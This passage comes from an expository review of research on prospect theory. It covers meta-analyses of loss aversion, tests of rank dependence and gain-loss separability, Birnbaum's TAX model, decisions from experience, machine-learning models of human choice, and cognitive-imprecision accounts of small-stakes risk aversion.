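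Unpublished papers had estimates about 0.25 lower, which would put the average near 1.7. But only 20 of the 150 papers were unpublished, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out results that nobody wrote up.

### Why another analysis found 1.31

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower average of 1.31. They used only published experiments that involved gambles with both gains and losses and whose original choice data they could get. They fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory, with one exponent for both gains and losses, to every data set instead of averaging the published estimates. This gave 19 estimates from 17 articles. The lower end of their confidence interval was 1.1, and only six of the estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

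The larger analysis includes estimates from surveys, stock prices and television game shows, each calculated with whatever formula the research team chose. Walasek and colleagues used one formula throughout, which prevents researchers from choosing the version that makes loss aversion look strongest but may fit some experiments badly. They also left out studies in which each question depended on earlier answers, such as those using Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method, because these could distort the fitting procedure. Comparing the two analyses doesn't show how much each of these decisions lowered the average.

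A third analysis, by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), used 109 estimates from studies of consumers choosing between brands. It found an average of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. All three averages are above 1, but the smaller two cast doubt on the common summary that losses count for twice as much as gains.

### Are people loss averse when little is at stake?

The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the evidence for loss aversion has other explanations. When an experimenter asks people to accept or reject a bet, rejecting it also leaves things as they are, so people may refuse out of inertia, without giving losses extra weight. Gal and Rucker raised the same objection to evidence from choices without risk, such as reluctance to trade away a mug. According to Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, they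 found the evidence from risky bets more convincing, but thought it showed an effect of particular conditions, such as substantial stakes, and not a general principle.

Ert and Erev, in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, had already identified several of these conditions in 2013. People were more likely to avoid losses when the safe option was the status quo, when the stakes were high and when the experiment also included very attractive gambles, which made the others look poor. Large numbers had a similar effect. In the same year, Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman reviewed 24 studies of gambles with even chances of winning or losing the same amount, and only four found that people avoided them. Yechiam later re-examined the early studies that Kahneman and Tversky had cited for loss aversion and concluded that the pair had overinterpreted them.

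In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) defended the concept of loss aversion with data from 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In one study, 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland decided whether to accept six coin tosses, each with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss that rose from €2 to €7. The researchers calculated λ by dividing €6 by the smallest loss a person refused, so someone who accepted a loss of €2 but refused €3 had a λ of 2. The average λ was above 1 in every sample, even for small sums.

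Mrkva and colleagues also asked people to put a price on features of a car. Those who knew more about a feature, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse about that feature but not about others. They see this as evidence against explanations based on ownership or the status quo, which imply that more experience with a product should strengthen people's attachment to what they have. The researchers suggest that people with little knowledge work out their preferences on the spot and tend to think about the possible loss first.

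However, a weakness of the list is that four of the six coin tosses favour the participant and only one is unfavourable. Someone who simply accepts the three best gambles would risk losing €2, €3 and €4, refuse to risk €5, and appear to have a λ of 1.2. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, tested whether such features had produced the result. With the original losses, but in dollars, only 23% of 400 online participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average λ was 1.46. Presenting the gambles in random order, instead of in order of increasing loss, lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32.

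They then gave 401 new participants a balanced list, with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 against the same $6 gain. Now 51% accepted the even bet, and the average λ was 0.92. The scoring partly explains this low average. A person who accepts a loss of $5 but refuses $6 could have a λ anywhere between 1 and 1.2, but scores 1. The scoring doesn't affect the acceptance rate, which shows no aversion to the even bet. Across five experiments with balanced lists, average λ was 1.16 for losses of around $40 and 1.54 for $100.

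This pattern could come from a curve that, like the one without a kink, becomes steeper for losses than for gains only as the amounts grow. If that is the typical curve, loss aversion can't explain why people refuse small bets. But these experiments used imaginary sums, and the students in the Rotterdam experiment on Rabin's paradox were clearly loss averse with only about €10 at stake.

### Does λ depend on the other gambles?

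Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported in 2015 that they could make loss aversion disappear by changing the ranges of gains and losses in an experiment. Participants seemed loss averse when gains went up to $40 and losses only up to $20, as in many earlier studies. When both had the same range, λ fell to about 1, and when losses had the wider range, it fell below 1.

The researchers had predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by comparing it with similar amounts they have recently seen. A gain of $10 is larger than half of the gains if they range evenly from zero to $20, but larger than only a quarter if they range evenly from zero to $40. A wide range of gains therefore makes each gain seem smaller, and an equal loss seem larger in comparison.

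Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different gambles in each condition. If people's choices depart systematically from prospect theory, different gambles can produce different estimates even when attitudes to losses are the same. André and de Langhe demonstrated this with simulated choices, then re-estimated λ using only the gambles that all participants had seen and found no difference between the conditions.

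Walasek, Mullett and Stewart accepted this criticism in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*. But they pointed out that people accepted these shared gambles at very different rates depending on the range, as decision by sampling predicts. Prospect theory with a fixed value function cannot explain this effect. It is still unclear whether the range changes the relative weight of losses or makes people more willing to accept gambles in general.

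Loss aversion is hard to measure because it can look like a general reluctance to gamble. Suppose one person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (a λ of 2), while another weighs them equally but accepts a bet only if the possible gain is at least $10 larger than the possible loss. Both need a possible gain of $20 to risk $10. The difference is clear only at other stakes. To risk $40, the first person needs a possible gain of $80 and the second needs $50. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart found that real experiments separate the two explanations poorly. André and de Langhe tried to separate them by examining how fast refusals increased with the stakes. They found no difference between the conditions, which suggests that the range changed people's general willingness to gamble and not their loss aversion.

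### Loss tolerance in the US population

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population, with real payments. One question offered a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. If the value function is straight on each side of zero and both outcomes get equal weight, a person should accept this bet only if λ is below .83.

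| | General population | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an even chance of +$10 or −$12 | 60% | 28% |
| Average prediction by 87 experts | 30% | 31% |
| Preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90 | 39% | 49% |

In the last row, where people could not lose, the general population was more cautious than the students and usually turned down a gamble worth $7.50 on average, so this group was not simply fonder of gambling.

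Chapman and colleagues estimated each person's λ with a program that chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. The program started with an estimate of considerable loss aversion and revised it as the person answered. Between 47% and 57% of the general population were loss tolerant (λ below 1), compared with 16% to 32% in the student samples and an average of 33% in eleven earlier studies. People with high cognitive ability were more often loss averse, which may explain why loss aversion was more common among students.

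Some earlier surveys of the general public had found strong loss aversion. One reported a median λ of 2.38, but none of its 56 gambles had a negative expected value. Under the usual assumption that people measure gains and losses from zero, such gambles are needed to detect people with strong loss tolerance, who would accept bad bets.

Chapman and colleagues also considered whether the house-money effect had made people bolder, but a model in which participants took their limited liability into account described their choices very poorly. Outside the survey, people estimated to be loss-tolerant were more likely to have gambled recently, held more of their assets in stocks and had fewer assets overall. These links would be surprising if the survey choices had reflected only inattention or confusion.

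### Is loss aversion a fixed trait?

Researchers usually apply prospect theory as if each person had one λ that holds across choices. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart tested this by randomly dividing the choices from a large earlier experiment into two halves and estimating each person's λ from each half. A person's rank in the first half barely predicted their rank in the second. Randomness in people's choices accounted for some of this instability, but the difference in gambles between the halves accounted for much more.

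Chapman and colleagues, by contrast, surveyed 2,000 people twice, six months apart, and found that λ was about as stable over time as their measures of risk aversion and patience. The two findings are compatible because the survey used the same procedure both times, while the other analysis changed the gambles. People may respond consistently to one kind of question without responding in quite the same way to another. The links with gambling and stock ownership suggest that their responses do partly carry over.

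Studies of who is most loss averse have also been inconsistent. Mrkva and colleagues found more loss aversion among older people, but Zeif and Yechiam found no relation with age when they repeated two of the tasks. Gupta and Mukherjee pooled seven studies in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion* (2025) and found a small effect of age, but their results depended on whether they treated age as a number or divided people into age groups. Loss aversion may also depend on how people learn about a gamble. In 2025, Busch and Pachur presented a re-analysis, *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?*, which suggests that people are more loss averse when they learn the possible outcomes by sampling them than when they read a description.

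An average λ near 2 can therefore be a poor guide to individual choices. Someone with a λ of 2 and a straight value function would risk losing $12 at even odds only if they could win at least $24, yet most people in the US survey accepted the same risk for a possible gain of $10.

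## Do probabilities and outcomes combine as the theory says?

Most estimates of curvature and loss aversion rely on the rule by which prospect theory combines values with decision weights. That rule makes four claims:

- People multiply the value of each outcome by its decision weight and add up the results.
- The weight of an outcome doesn't depend on how large the outcome is.
- In cumulative prospect theory, the weight depends on the outcome's rank as well as its probability.
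- In a gamble with both gains and losses, people evaluate the two parts separately and then add them.

Researchers have rarely tested these claims directly. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) point out in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* that most studies estimate the theory from gambles with two outcomes, where several of the claims hardly matter.

### Value times weight

For a gamble with a single prize, the theory's value is w(p)v(x). Choices among such gambles can't determine the two functions separately, because raising both to the same power leaves the order of the products, and therefore every choice, unchanged. Bernheim and Sprenger fitted a value function with an exponent of .941 to gambles of this kind. In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) show that a straight value function fits the same answers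 exactly as well if the weights are raised to the power 1/.941. Gambles with one prize can therefore support the idea that people multiply the two factors, but can't show how much of people's caution comes from each.

The same difficulty affects the claim that weights don't depend on the size of outcomes. When people become more cautious about long shots as the prizes grow, the weights may be changing, or the value function may flatten faster than a power curve. Hogarth and Einhorn found a similar shift at even odds, which is harder to explain with fixed weights. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that weights might depend on "the number, the spacing and the level of outcomes". They left these effects out because they doubted that the greater accuracy would justify a more complicated theory with less predictive power.

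### Does rank change the weight?

Bernheim and Sprenger tested rank dependence with gambles that have three outcomes. Suppose a gamble offers a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. The experimenters raise the $24 to $29 and ask how far the $18 can fall before the change stops being worthwhile. Someone who cares only about expected value would accept a fall of $5, while someone who gives the $24 less weight than the $18 would accept a smaller one.

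In expected utility theory and in the 1979 equation, X is irrelevant because it is the same before and after the change. In cumulative prospect theory, the weight of the $24 depends on whether X is above or below it. If X is $23, the $24 is the best outcome, and by the 1992 estimates its weight is w(.3) = .318. If X is $30, the $24 is second best, and its weight is w(.7) − w(.4) = .164. The weight of the $18 is the same in both cases. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, an earlier draft of the article, calculates that the acceptable fall should be $3.22 when X is $23 and $1.67 when X is $30.

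The participants' answers averaged $4.32 when X was below $24 and $4.34 when it was above. Bernheim and Sprenger repeated the test with two other sets of probabilities. The answers never changed by more than 3%, while the standard estimates predicted changes of 22% to 46%.

Cumulative prospect theory could explain this result alone if the weighting function were a straight line, because rank would then make no difference. To check, Bernheim and Sprenger kept the ranks the same and varied the probabilities. The answers implied that the weighting function is about 19% flatter between .4 and .7 than between .7 and .9. But if weights depend on rank, the answers to the first test imply the same slope from .4 to .9, so cumulative prospect theory cannot explain both results.

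The experiment is also evidence against Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which people compare an outcome with all the outcomes they thought might happen. Even without decision weights, that model predicts a jump in the opposite direction when X passes $24.

### The defence and the follow-up

Abdellaoui and colleagues replied that the experiment had measured mental shortcuts instead of preferences. Each participant answered 980 questions, most of them about gambles that differed by only a few dollars. The left-hand column always showed the shared outcome, X, so people could easily learn to ignore it, and someone who ignores X cannot react to its rank. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated this objection. In a second experiment they raised X by $4 and lowered both other outcomes, so the two gambles shared no outcome, and they still found no effect of rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues consider those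 questions even more complicated and the stakes just as trivial.

They also cite two older studies that tried to keep people from taking shortcuts. Weber and Kirsner (1997) asked people to price gambles instead of choosing between them, and found that weights did depend on rank. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg (2007) used larger differences between outcomes, a visual display and filler questions, and found the same. But the gambles in this second study depended on events with unknown probabilities, and some of the weights changed even when the ranks did not, which no version of cumulative prospect theory allows.

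Another part of the defence is that a move from the middle rank to the best rank is a poor place to look for an effect, because several studies had found little or no increase in weight there. This makes the result less surprising, but it also implies that the 1992 curve is wrong, since the weight almost doubles on that curve. Birnbaum and McIntosh found in 1996 that weights fell where the theory predicts they should rise.

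Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test with almost 700 online participants under seven conditions. They showed the odds visually and had each person practise by drawing from the gamble 18 times. In six conditions people made only nine decisions, and in five the outcomes were four or sixteen times as large as before. The researchers also added gambles in which X was the worst outcome. The table compares the average answers, scaled to a $5 increase, with the predictions of the 1992 estimates.

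| Rank of the shared outcome X | Predicted fall | 2020 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | $9.40 | – | $4.47 |
| Middle | $3.22 | $4.32 | $4.34 |
| Best | $1.67 | $4.34 | $4.39 |

In another set of questions, X differed by $1 between the two gambles, so that people could not cancel it. Their answers showed that they noticed the dollar, but rank again made almost no difference.

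Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, objected that the follow-up had mostly enlarged the outcomes, not the differences between them, which give people a reason to think carefully. Only one condition combined real payments with a larger difference, of $20. Rank seemed to matter there by about 15%, but in the opposite direction from the 1992 curve, and one borderline result among seven conditions could easily be due to chance. Wakker also warned that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. The combined answers can't rule out a small effect, but they are precise enough to rule out anything close to the predicted one.

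The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, Wakker (2024) admits he had not noticed that the test with varying probabilities avoids the measurement problem with single-prize gambles. He also accepts that the test's result, together with the lack of a rank effect, violates cumulative prospect theory. But he considers this a roundabout way to show something already known, that the total weight of two chances can depend on whether their outcomes are the same.

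### Splitting an outcome in two

In cumulative prospect theory, a 15% chance of $50 is worth the same if the experimenter describes it as a 10% chance of $50 and a separate 5% chance of $50. The 1979 theory reached the same result by assuming that people combine identical outcomes during editing. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has devised many pairs of gambles to show that they often don't. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, collect several of his results:

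| First gamble | Second gamble | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| 85% $100, 15% $50 | 95% $100, 5% $7 | 74% |
| 85% $100, 10% $50, 5% $50 | 85% $100, 10% $100, 5% $7 | 38% |
| 90% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 | 85% $96, 5% $90, 10% $12 | 27% |
| 80% $110, 10% $44, 10% $40 | 80% $110, 10% $96, 10% $10 | 33% |
| 80% $96, 10% $44, 10% $40 | 90% $96, 10% $10 | 67% |

The top two rows show the same pair of gambles, but the second row splits an outcome in each. The split makes the first gamble look worse because it affects the worse outcome, and makes the second look better because it affects the better one, so the majority choice reverses.

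In the third row, the first gamble dominates the second. Both are variations on a gamble with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. The first replaces part of the chance of $12 with a chance of $14, and the second replaces part of the chance of $96 with a chance of $90. Yet 73% chose the second gamble. Cumulative prospect theory replaced the 1979 equation largely to rule out such choices, and it cannot predict them with any value function or weighting function.

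The last two rows differ only in that an 80% chance of $110, which both gambles share, becomes an 80% chance of $96. The order of the outcomes stays the same, so cumulative prospect theory gives them the same weights and predicts the same preference. But the majority preference again switches in the last row, where the second gamble's two chances of $96 are shown as one.

*Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory* (Birnbaum, 2004) reports four studies with 3,440 participants, which examined four paradoxes. People's failure to combine identical outcomes can explain all four paradoxes.

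### Birnbaum's rival model

Birnbaum's own explanation is a model called transfer of attention exchange, or TAX. People first give each listed outcome an amount of attention that depends on its probability, and then shift some attention from better outcomes to worse ones. Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, gives the formula for a gamble with a chance p of the better outcome x and otherwise y:

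TAX = [a·u(x) + b·u(y)] / (a + b),

where a = t(p) − δt(p)/3 and b = t(1 − p) + δt(p)/3. Here t(p) is the initial attention and δ sets how much of it moves. Dividing by a + b makes the result a weighted average. For a coin toss with δ equal to 1, the better outcome loses a third of its attention to the worse one, which leaves weights of one third and two thirds. If the utility of money is a straight line, an even chance of $100 is then worth $33. The person is risk averse without any curvature.

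With three outcomes, a quarter of each outcome's attention moves to every outcome below it. If t(p) is p^.7, a typical choice for this model, the dominant gamble in the table's third row is worth about $46 and the dominated one about $63. The dominated gamble has the higher value because its separate 5% chance of $90 gets much more attention than it would as part of a 90% chance. In the dominant gamble, the $14 gets this extra attention.

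Kellen and colleagues ran a new experiment and confirmed that the paradoxes are robust. They then compared three models, and an extended version of decision field theory did better than both cumulative prospect theory and TAX. In decision field theory, people's attention moves randomly among the possible outcomes and they gradually build up a preference. Birnbaum's results are therefore stronger evidence against cumulative prospect theory than for his own model, TAX.

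Studies also disagree about whether splitting an outcome usually raises or lowers a gamble's value. Bernheim and Sprenger used real payments to measure certainty equivalents for gambles such as a 60% chance of $30 and a 40% chance of $20. When they divided an outcome into two slightly different sums, people valued the gamble less. The 1979 equation predicts that they would value it more, and cumulative prospect theory predicts almost no change. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities without regard to rank but dislike gambles with many outcomes. Wakker counted 17 papers on the question. Three, including Bernheim and Sprenger's, mainly reported such a dislike, nine mainly reported the opposite, and five found about as much of each. He concludes that the number of outcomes is a poor basis for a new theory. But the mixed results are also a problem for cumulative prospect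 theory, which predicts that splitting has no effect.

### Gains and losses in the same gamble

Because prospect theory simply adds the two parts of a mixed gamble, a gamble whose gains and losses are both better than another's must also be better as a whole. Wu and Markle (2008), in *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory*, found that people violate this rule. In one of their tests, each sum has a 25% chance:

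| | Gamble F | Gamble G | Usual preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only (otherwise nothing) | $2,000 or $800 | $1,600 or $1,200 | G |
| Losses only (otherwise nothing) | −$800 or −$1,000 | −$200 or −$1,600 | G |
| All four sums | $2,000, $800, −$800 or −$1,000 | $1,600, $1,200, −$200 or −$1,600 | F |

If V is the value of a gamble, the preferences in the first two rows mean that V(G gains) > V(F gains) and V(G losses) > V(F losses). Adding the two inequalities gives V(G) > V(F), but most people chose F. Loss aversion cannot explain the reversal, because λ multiplies the losses in both gambles and doesn't change which losses are better. Expected value cannot explain it either, because it is $250 for both complete gambles.

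The 1992 estimates predict F in all three rows. This is correct for the complete mixed gambles but wrong for both of their parts, so a test of the mixed gambles alone would seem to support the theory.

Wu and Markle suggest that people are less sensitive to differences in probability when a gamble mixes gains and losses. Their modified theory uses different weights for mixed gambles but still assumes that people combine identical outcomes. In *Gain–loss separability and coalescing in risky decision making*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2007) tested that assumption and the assumption that people evaluate gains and losses separately. They found systematic violations of both, contrary to the 1979 theory, the 1992 theory and the modified version. The TAX model allows for both violations.

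These results also affect the measurement of loss aversion. Researchers often estimate the weights from gambles with only gains or only losses, then use them to calculate λ from mixed gambles. *Revisiting the Gain–Loss Separability Assumption in Prospect Theory* warns that results from one kind of gamble may not apply to the other. If the weights differ in mixed gambles, the estimate of λ will be wrong.

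### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, people read the probabilities, but outside the laboratory they often have to learn them by trial and error. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations. One group of students read descriptions of the gambles. The other group could press each of two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, before one choice that counted.

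| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of 32 | 48% | 20% |

The first choice has the same odds and payoff ratio as Problem 3 from 1979. Students who read the odds mostly took the sure amount, as in the original, while those who learned from experience by sampling mostly gambled. In both rows, those who sampled behaved as if they gave the rarer outcome too little weight, whether it was winning nothing or winning 32.

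But the students may not have seen the rare outcome often enough. The median student sampled only 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. A person who never sees the prize may ignore it even if they weight the outcomes they did see exactly as prospect theory says.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) examined more than 70,000 choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference in choices between people who read the odds and people who learned them from experience. A smaller difference remained when people's samples matched the true odds, and there were signs of different decision weights when one option was safe. By contrast, *The Reversed Description–Experience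 Gap* (Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, 2016) found that, after allowing for sampling errors, people who learned from experience overweighted small probabilities even more than people who read the odds. How people learn the odds clearly affects their choices, but it is less clear whether it changes the weighting function in a consistent direction.

### Predicting thousands of choices

A paradox can show that a theory is false without showing how often its predictions fail. To measure that, researchers need many gambles that were not chosen to contradict a particular theory. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected online choices for almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They had a computer learn which shapes of the value and weighting functions best predicted the choices, rather than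 fixing the formulas in advance.

Prospect theory predicted the choices better than expected utility theory. In both theories, the value of a gamble doesn't depend on the alternative. A neural network that could evaluate both gambles together predicted the choices better still, once it had enough data. Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model that could match the network. Their best one still multiplies values by weights, but it has two value functions and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles determines how much each function counts. In this model, the weight people give a probability can therefore vary from one choice to another.

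The contest's results did not particularly support rank dependence. Wakker defends rank dependence, but he lists this study among several in which weights that ignore an outcome's rank predicted about as well as rank-dependent weights for gambles with up to roughly four outcomes.

Some of what the computer learned may reflect the online participants more than people in general. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the online choices with choices from a laboratory study. When one gamble dominated the other, the online choices were closer to an even split, which suggests that many participants were guessing or not paying attention. They then trained a network on the laboratory choices and added a model of this noise. The combined model predicted the online choices better than every other model that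 had not been trained on them, so a more complicated theory can predict choices better than its rivals partly because it captures careless answers.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open prediction contest. The winning model combined machine learning with a psychological theory called BEAST, and also outperformed purely data-driven networks on choice data from Peterson and colleagues. BEAST, which has no weighting function, assumes that people add a gamble's expected value to the average of a few outcomes that they imagine, sometimes as if all outcomes were equally likely.

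These disagreements matter much less for gambles with one or two gains. The two versions of prospect theory value such gambles identically, and an even chance of $100 is worth about $37 by the 1992 estimates and $33 in Birnbaum's model. Multiplying a flattening value function by a curved probability weight remains a good approximation for these gambles, even if other theories fit the same choices. When a gamble has three or more outcomes, people's choices depend on how the experimenter lists the outcomes, and they depend on rank much less than the 1992 estimates imply. The value of such a gamble is also not simply the value of its gains plus the value of its losses.

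The 1979 equation is unsuitable for gambles with many outcomes, because it weights each outcome's probability separately and can therefore value a gamble above its largest prize. Rank dependence avoids this problem and has had some success with real investments. Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang (2016) used cumulative prospect theory to value the past 60 monthly returns of individual stocks. Stocks with high values tended to earn less afterwards, as if investors had paid too much for stocks that resembled lottery tickets. Separate weighting could not have singled out these stocks, because it gives all 60 months the same weight.

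## Does the value function come from the way people perceive magnitudes?

Kahneman and Tversky based the flattening of the value function on an analogy with perception, which Weber and Fechner had studied. But the analogy doesn't explain why gains of 1,100 and 1,200 seem closer together than gains of 100 and 200. People may care less about an extra 100 when they are already gaining 1,100. Or they may care just as much, but perceive the size of each sum only imprecisely. In that case, the value function would describe an error of perception and not what people want.

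### Matching money to loudness

Galanter and Pliner (1974) measured reactions to money without gambles in *Cross-Modality Matching of Money Against Other Continua*, which Kahneman and Tversky cited in 1979. In cross-modality matching, a person pairs stimuli of two different kinds that seem equally intense. Here, people matched sums of money to the loudness of sounds. For losses, the matches gave a power curve with an exponent of .59, and a check with bitter solutions gave .63. With an exponent of .59, a loss twice as large feels only about 1.5 times as bad. In the Dutch survey of risky choices, the exponent was .83, so a loss twice as large counted about 1.8 times as much.

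The estimated exponent for money depends on an assumption about loudness. If the loudness of a sound of intensity s grows as s^a, and the unpleasantness of a loss x grows as x^b, people will match sounds to losses so that s^a = x^b, or s = x^(b/a). The matches show only the ratio b/a, so researchers need a separate estimate of a. Psychologists usually got one by asking people to assign numbers to sounds, which works only if people perceive numbers in proportion to their size. If larger numbers seem closer together than they are, the estimated exponent for money is too high.

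Like other ratings made without risk, these matches may not reflect the values that guide people's choices. They also can't show whether a loss of $200 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of $100, or whether the number 200 seems less than twice as large as 100.

### A noisy sense of number

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) proposes a model in which all caution about small gambles comes from imprecise perception. In this model, a person can repeat the printed sums exactly and still judge a gamble by an approximate sense of their size, much as one estimates a crowd without counting. Printed numbers seem to evoke such a sense. When people recall prices, for example, their errors grow in proportion to the price.

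The model has three steps:

1. **Encoding.** An amount X creates a mental impression r that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. On average r equals log X, and its standard deviation is ν, however large the amount.
2. **Decoding.** The person combines the impression with a prior, their expectation of which amounts are common. On a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is a weighted average of the impression and a typical amount. The impression has the weight β = σ²/(σ² + ν²), where σ is the spread of the amounts the person expects.
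3. **Choice.** The person takes a chance p of winning X over a sure amount C if p times the estimate of X is greater than the estimate of C.

Relying partly on the prior makes sense because an unusually large impression is probably partly an error. But it also makes the ratio between large and small sums seem smaller than it is. Suppose β is ½ and the typical amount is $10. An impression that corresponds to $40 leads to an estimate of about $20, halfway between $10 and $40 on a logarithmic scale. One that corresponds to $10 leads to an estimate of about $10. The $40 therefore seems only twice as large as the $10, and an even chance of winning it seems no better than a sure $10.

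In general, the two estimates are e^(a + βr_X) and e^(a + βr_C), where a is the same constant in both. Taking logarithms, the person gambles when

r_X − r_C > (1/β)·log(1/p).

The difference between the two impressions is log(X/C) on average, with a standard deviation of √2·ν. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of gambling is

Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/β)·log(1/p)] / (√2·ν) ).

This equals one half when the expression in square brackets is zero, so the person is indifferent when

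X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

For a fair gamble, X/C is 1/p. Since β is below 1 whenever there is any noise, the person needs a larger prize than a fair gamble offers. Khaw and colleagues illustrate this with a participant in an experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee (1951), who could pay five cents for an even chance of winning a prize. A ν of .07 and a σ of .26 fit his choices well. With these values, β is about .93, so the prize must be 2^(1/.93), or about 2.10, times the price, which is 10.5 cents instead of the fair 10. His actual point of indifference was about 10.7 cents.

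We can use the formulas to see what happens as perception gets noisier. The table assumes a 58% chance of winning and a σ of .35.

| Noise, ν | β | Prize needed to match a sure $10 | How often the person prefers a 58% chance of $20 to a sure $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $17.24 | 100% |
| .10 | .92 | $18.02 | 77% |
| .20 | .75 | $20.60 | 46% |
| .35 | .50 | $29.72 | 21% |

The person in the model wants as much money as possible on average, and the rule achieves this as well as their imprecise impressions allow. No step involves a curved utility, yet their choices look as if they valued each sum x at x^β, the power curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. An exponent of .88 would require ν to be a little more than a third of σ.

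The model depends only on the ratio of X to C, so unlike a curved utility of wealth, it implies that people are as cautious with a few cents at stake as with a few hundred dollars.

### Testing the model

To test this, Khaw and colleagues had each of 20 Columbia students make several hundred choices between a sure sum and a 58% chance of a prize. The sure sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers and even odds so that the students would judge the options instead of calculating. Each choice came up several times in random order, which showed how often a student answered the same question differently.

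As the model predicts, how often the students gambled depended mainly on the ratio of the two sums and hardly on their size. But when the sure sum was $31.40, the largest offered, the students responded less to increases in the prize. Even with this exception, a single curve for all stakes described the data better than a separate curve for each sure sum, once the comparison penalized the extra parameters.

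A fixed power value function would also make the size of the stakes irrelevant, so that result doesn't distinguish the model from prospect theory. The pattern of errors is better evidence. Khaw and colleagues compared their model with versions of expected utility and prospect theory in which people value each option by a power curve and then make a random error. Their model fitted much better with the same number of parameters. It also explains why the students whose choices were more random tended to be more cautious. In the table, a higher ν leads to both more randomness and more caution, while in the other models the two have separate causes.

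Barretto-García and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a task without money, in which people judged which of two groups of dots was larger. Khaw and colleagues report that participants who made noisier judgements about dots also made more random and more cautious choices about money. Barretto-García and colleagues' published study (2023) also links risk aversion to brain activity. These are correlations between people, though, and effort or general ability, for example, could affect both tasks.

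Experiments that make the same people less precise are more informative. Several have found that people choose more cautiously while remembering a list of letters or numbers. Another found that the memory task mainly made choices more random, and that the small increase in caution could be due to chance. Khaw and colleagues object that that experiment measured caution with a model that doesn't fit their own data.

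### Why bids change with the stakes

If only the ratio of the sums matters, the model seems to conflict with Scholten and Read's evidence that people become more cautious about gains as the stakes rise. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, argue that what researchers find depends on how they ask. They had 28 students move a slider to show how much they would pay to take a gamble or to avoid one. The prize or loss was between $5.55 and $22.20, with a probability between 5% and 95%. Each gamble appeared eight times, and one randomly chosen bid counted for real money.

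The students' bids showed the fourfold pattern, but they also rose less than in proportion to the stakes. At a 20% chance, the students bid more than the expected value for small prizes and less for larger ones, with the reverse pattern of risk attitudes for losses. The effect was strongest for small probabilities and about equal for gains and losses. For each probability, the average bid fitted the formula

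log(bid/expected value) = a − (1 − γ)·log X,

where a depends on the probability and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is .8, doubling the prize raises the bid by only 74%.

The pull towards typical amounts explains the formula. When people choose between a prize and a particular sure sum, they have a noisy impression of each. If the impressions are equally noisy, the pull affects both in the same way, so only the ratio of the two amounts matters. When people bid, they match their noisy impression of the prize to a point on a scale of all possible bids. A large prize seems closer to the typical one than it is, so they bid too low. Khaw and colleagues add that people have little reason to think hard about a prize they are unlikely to win. Their impression of such a prize is noisier, which makes the effect stronger.

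This model has three adjustable parameters, for noise in perceiving the probability, the prize and the bid. After a penalty for extra parameters, it described the median student's bids better than formulas that had at least 66 parameters and no basis in psychological theory. It also predicts that a gamble's certainty equivalent depends on whether people choose or bid. Prospect theory can't predict this, because it gives each gamble a single value, which implies the same certainty equivalent in both cases.

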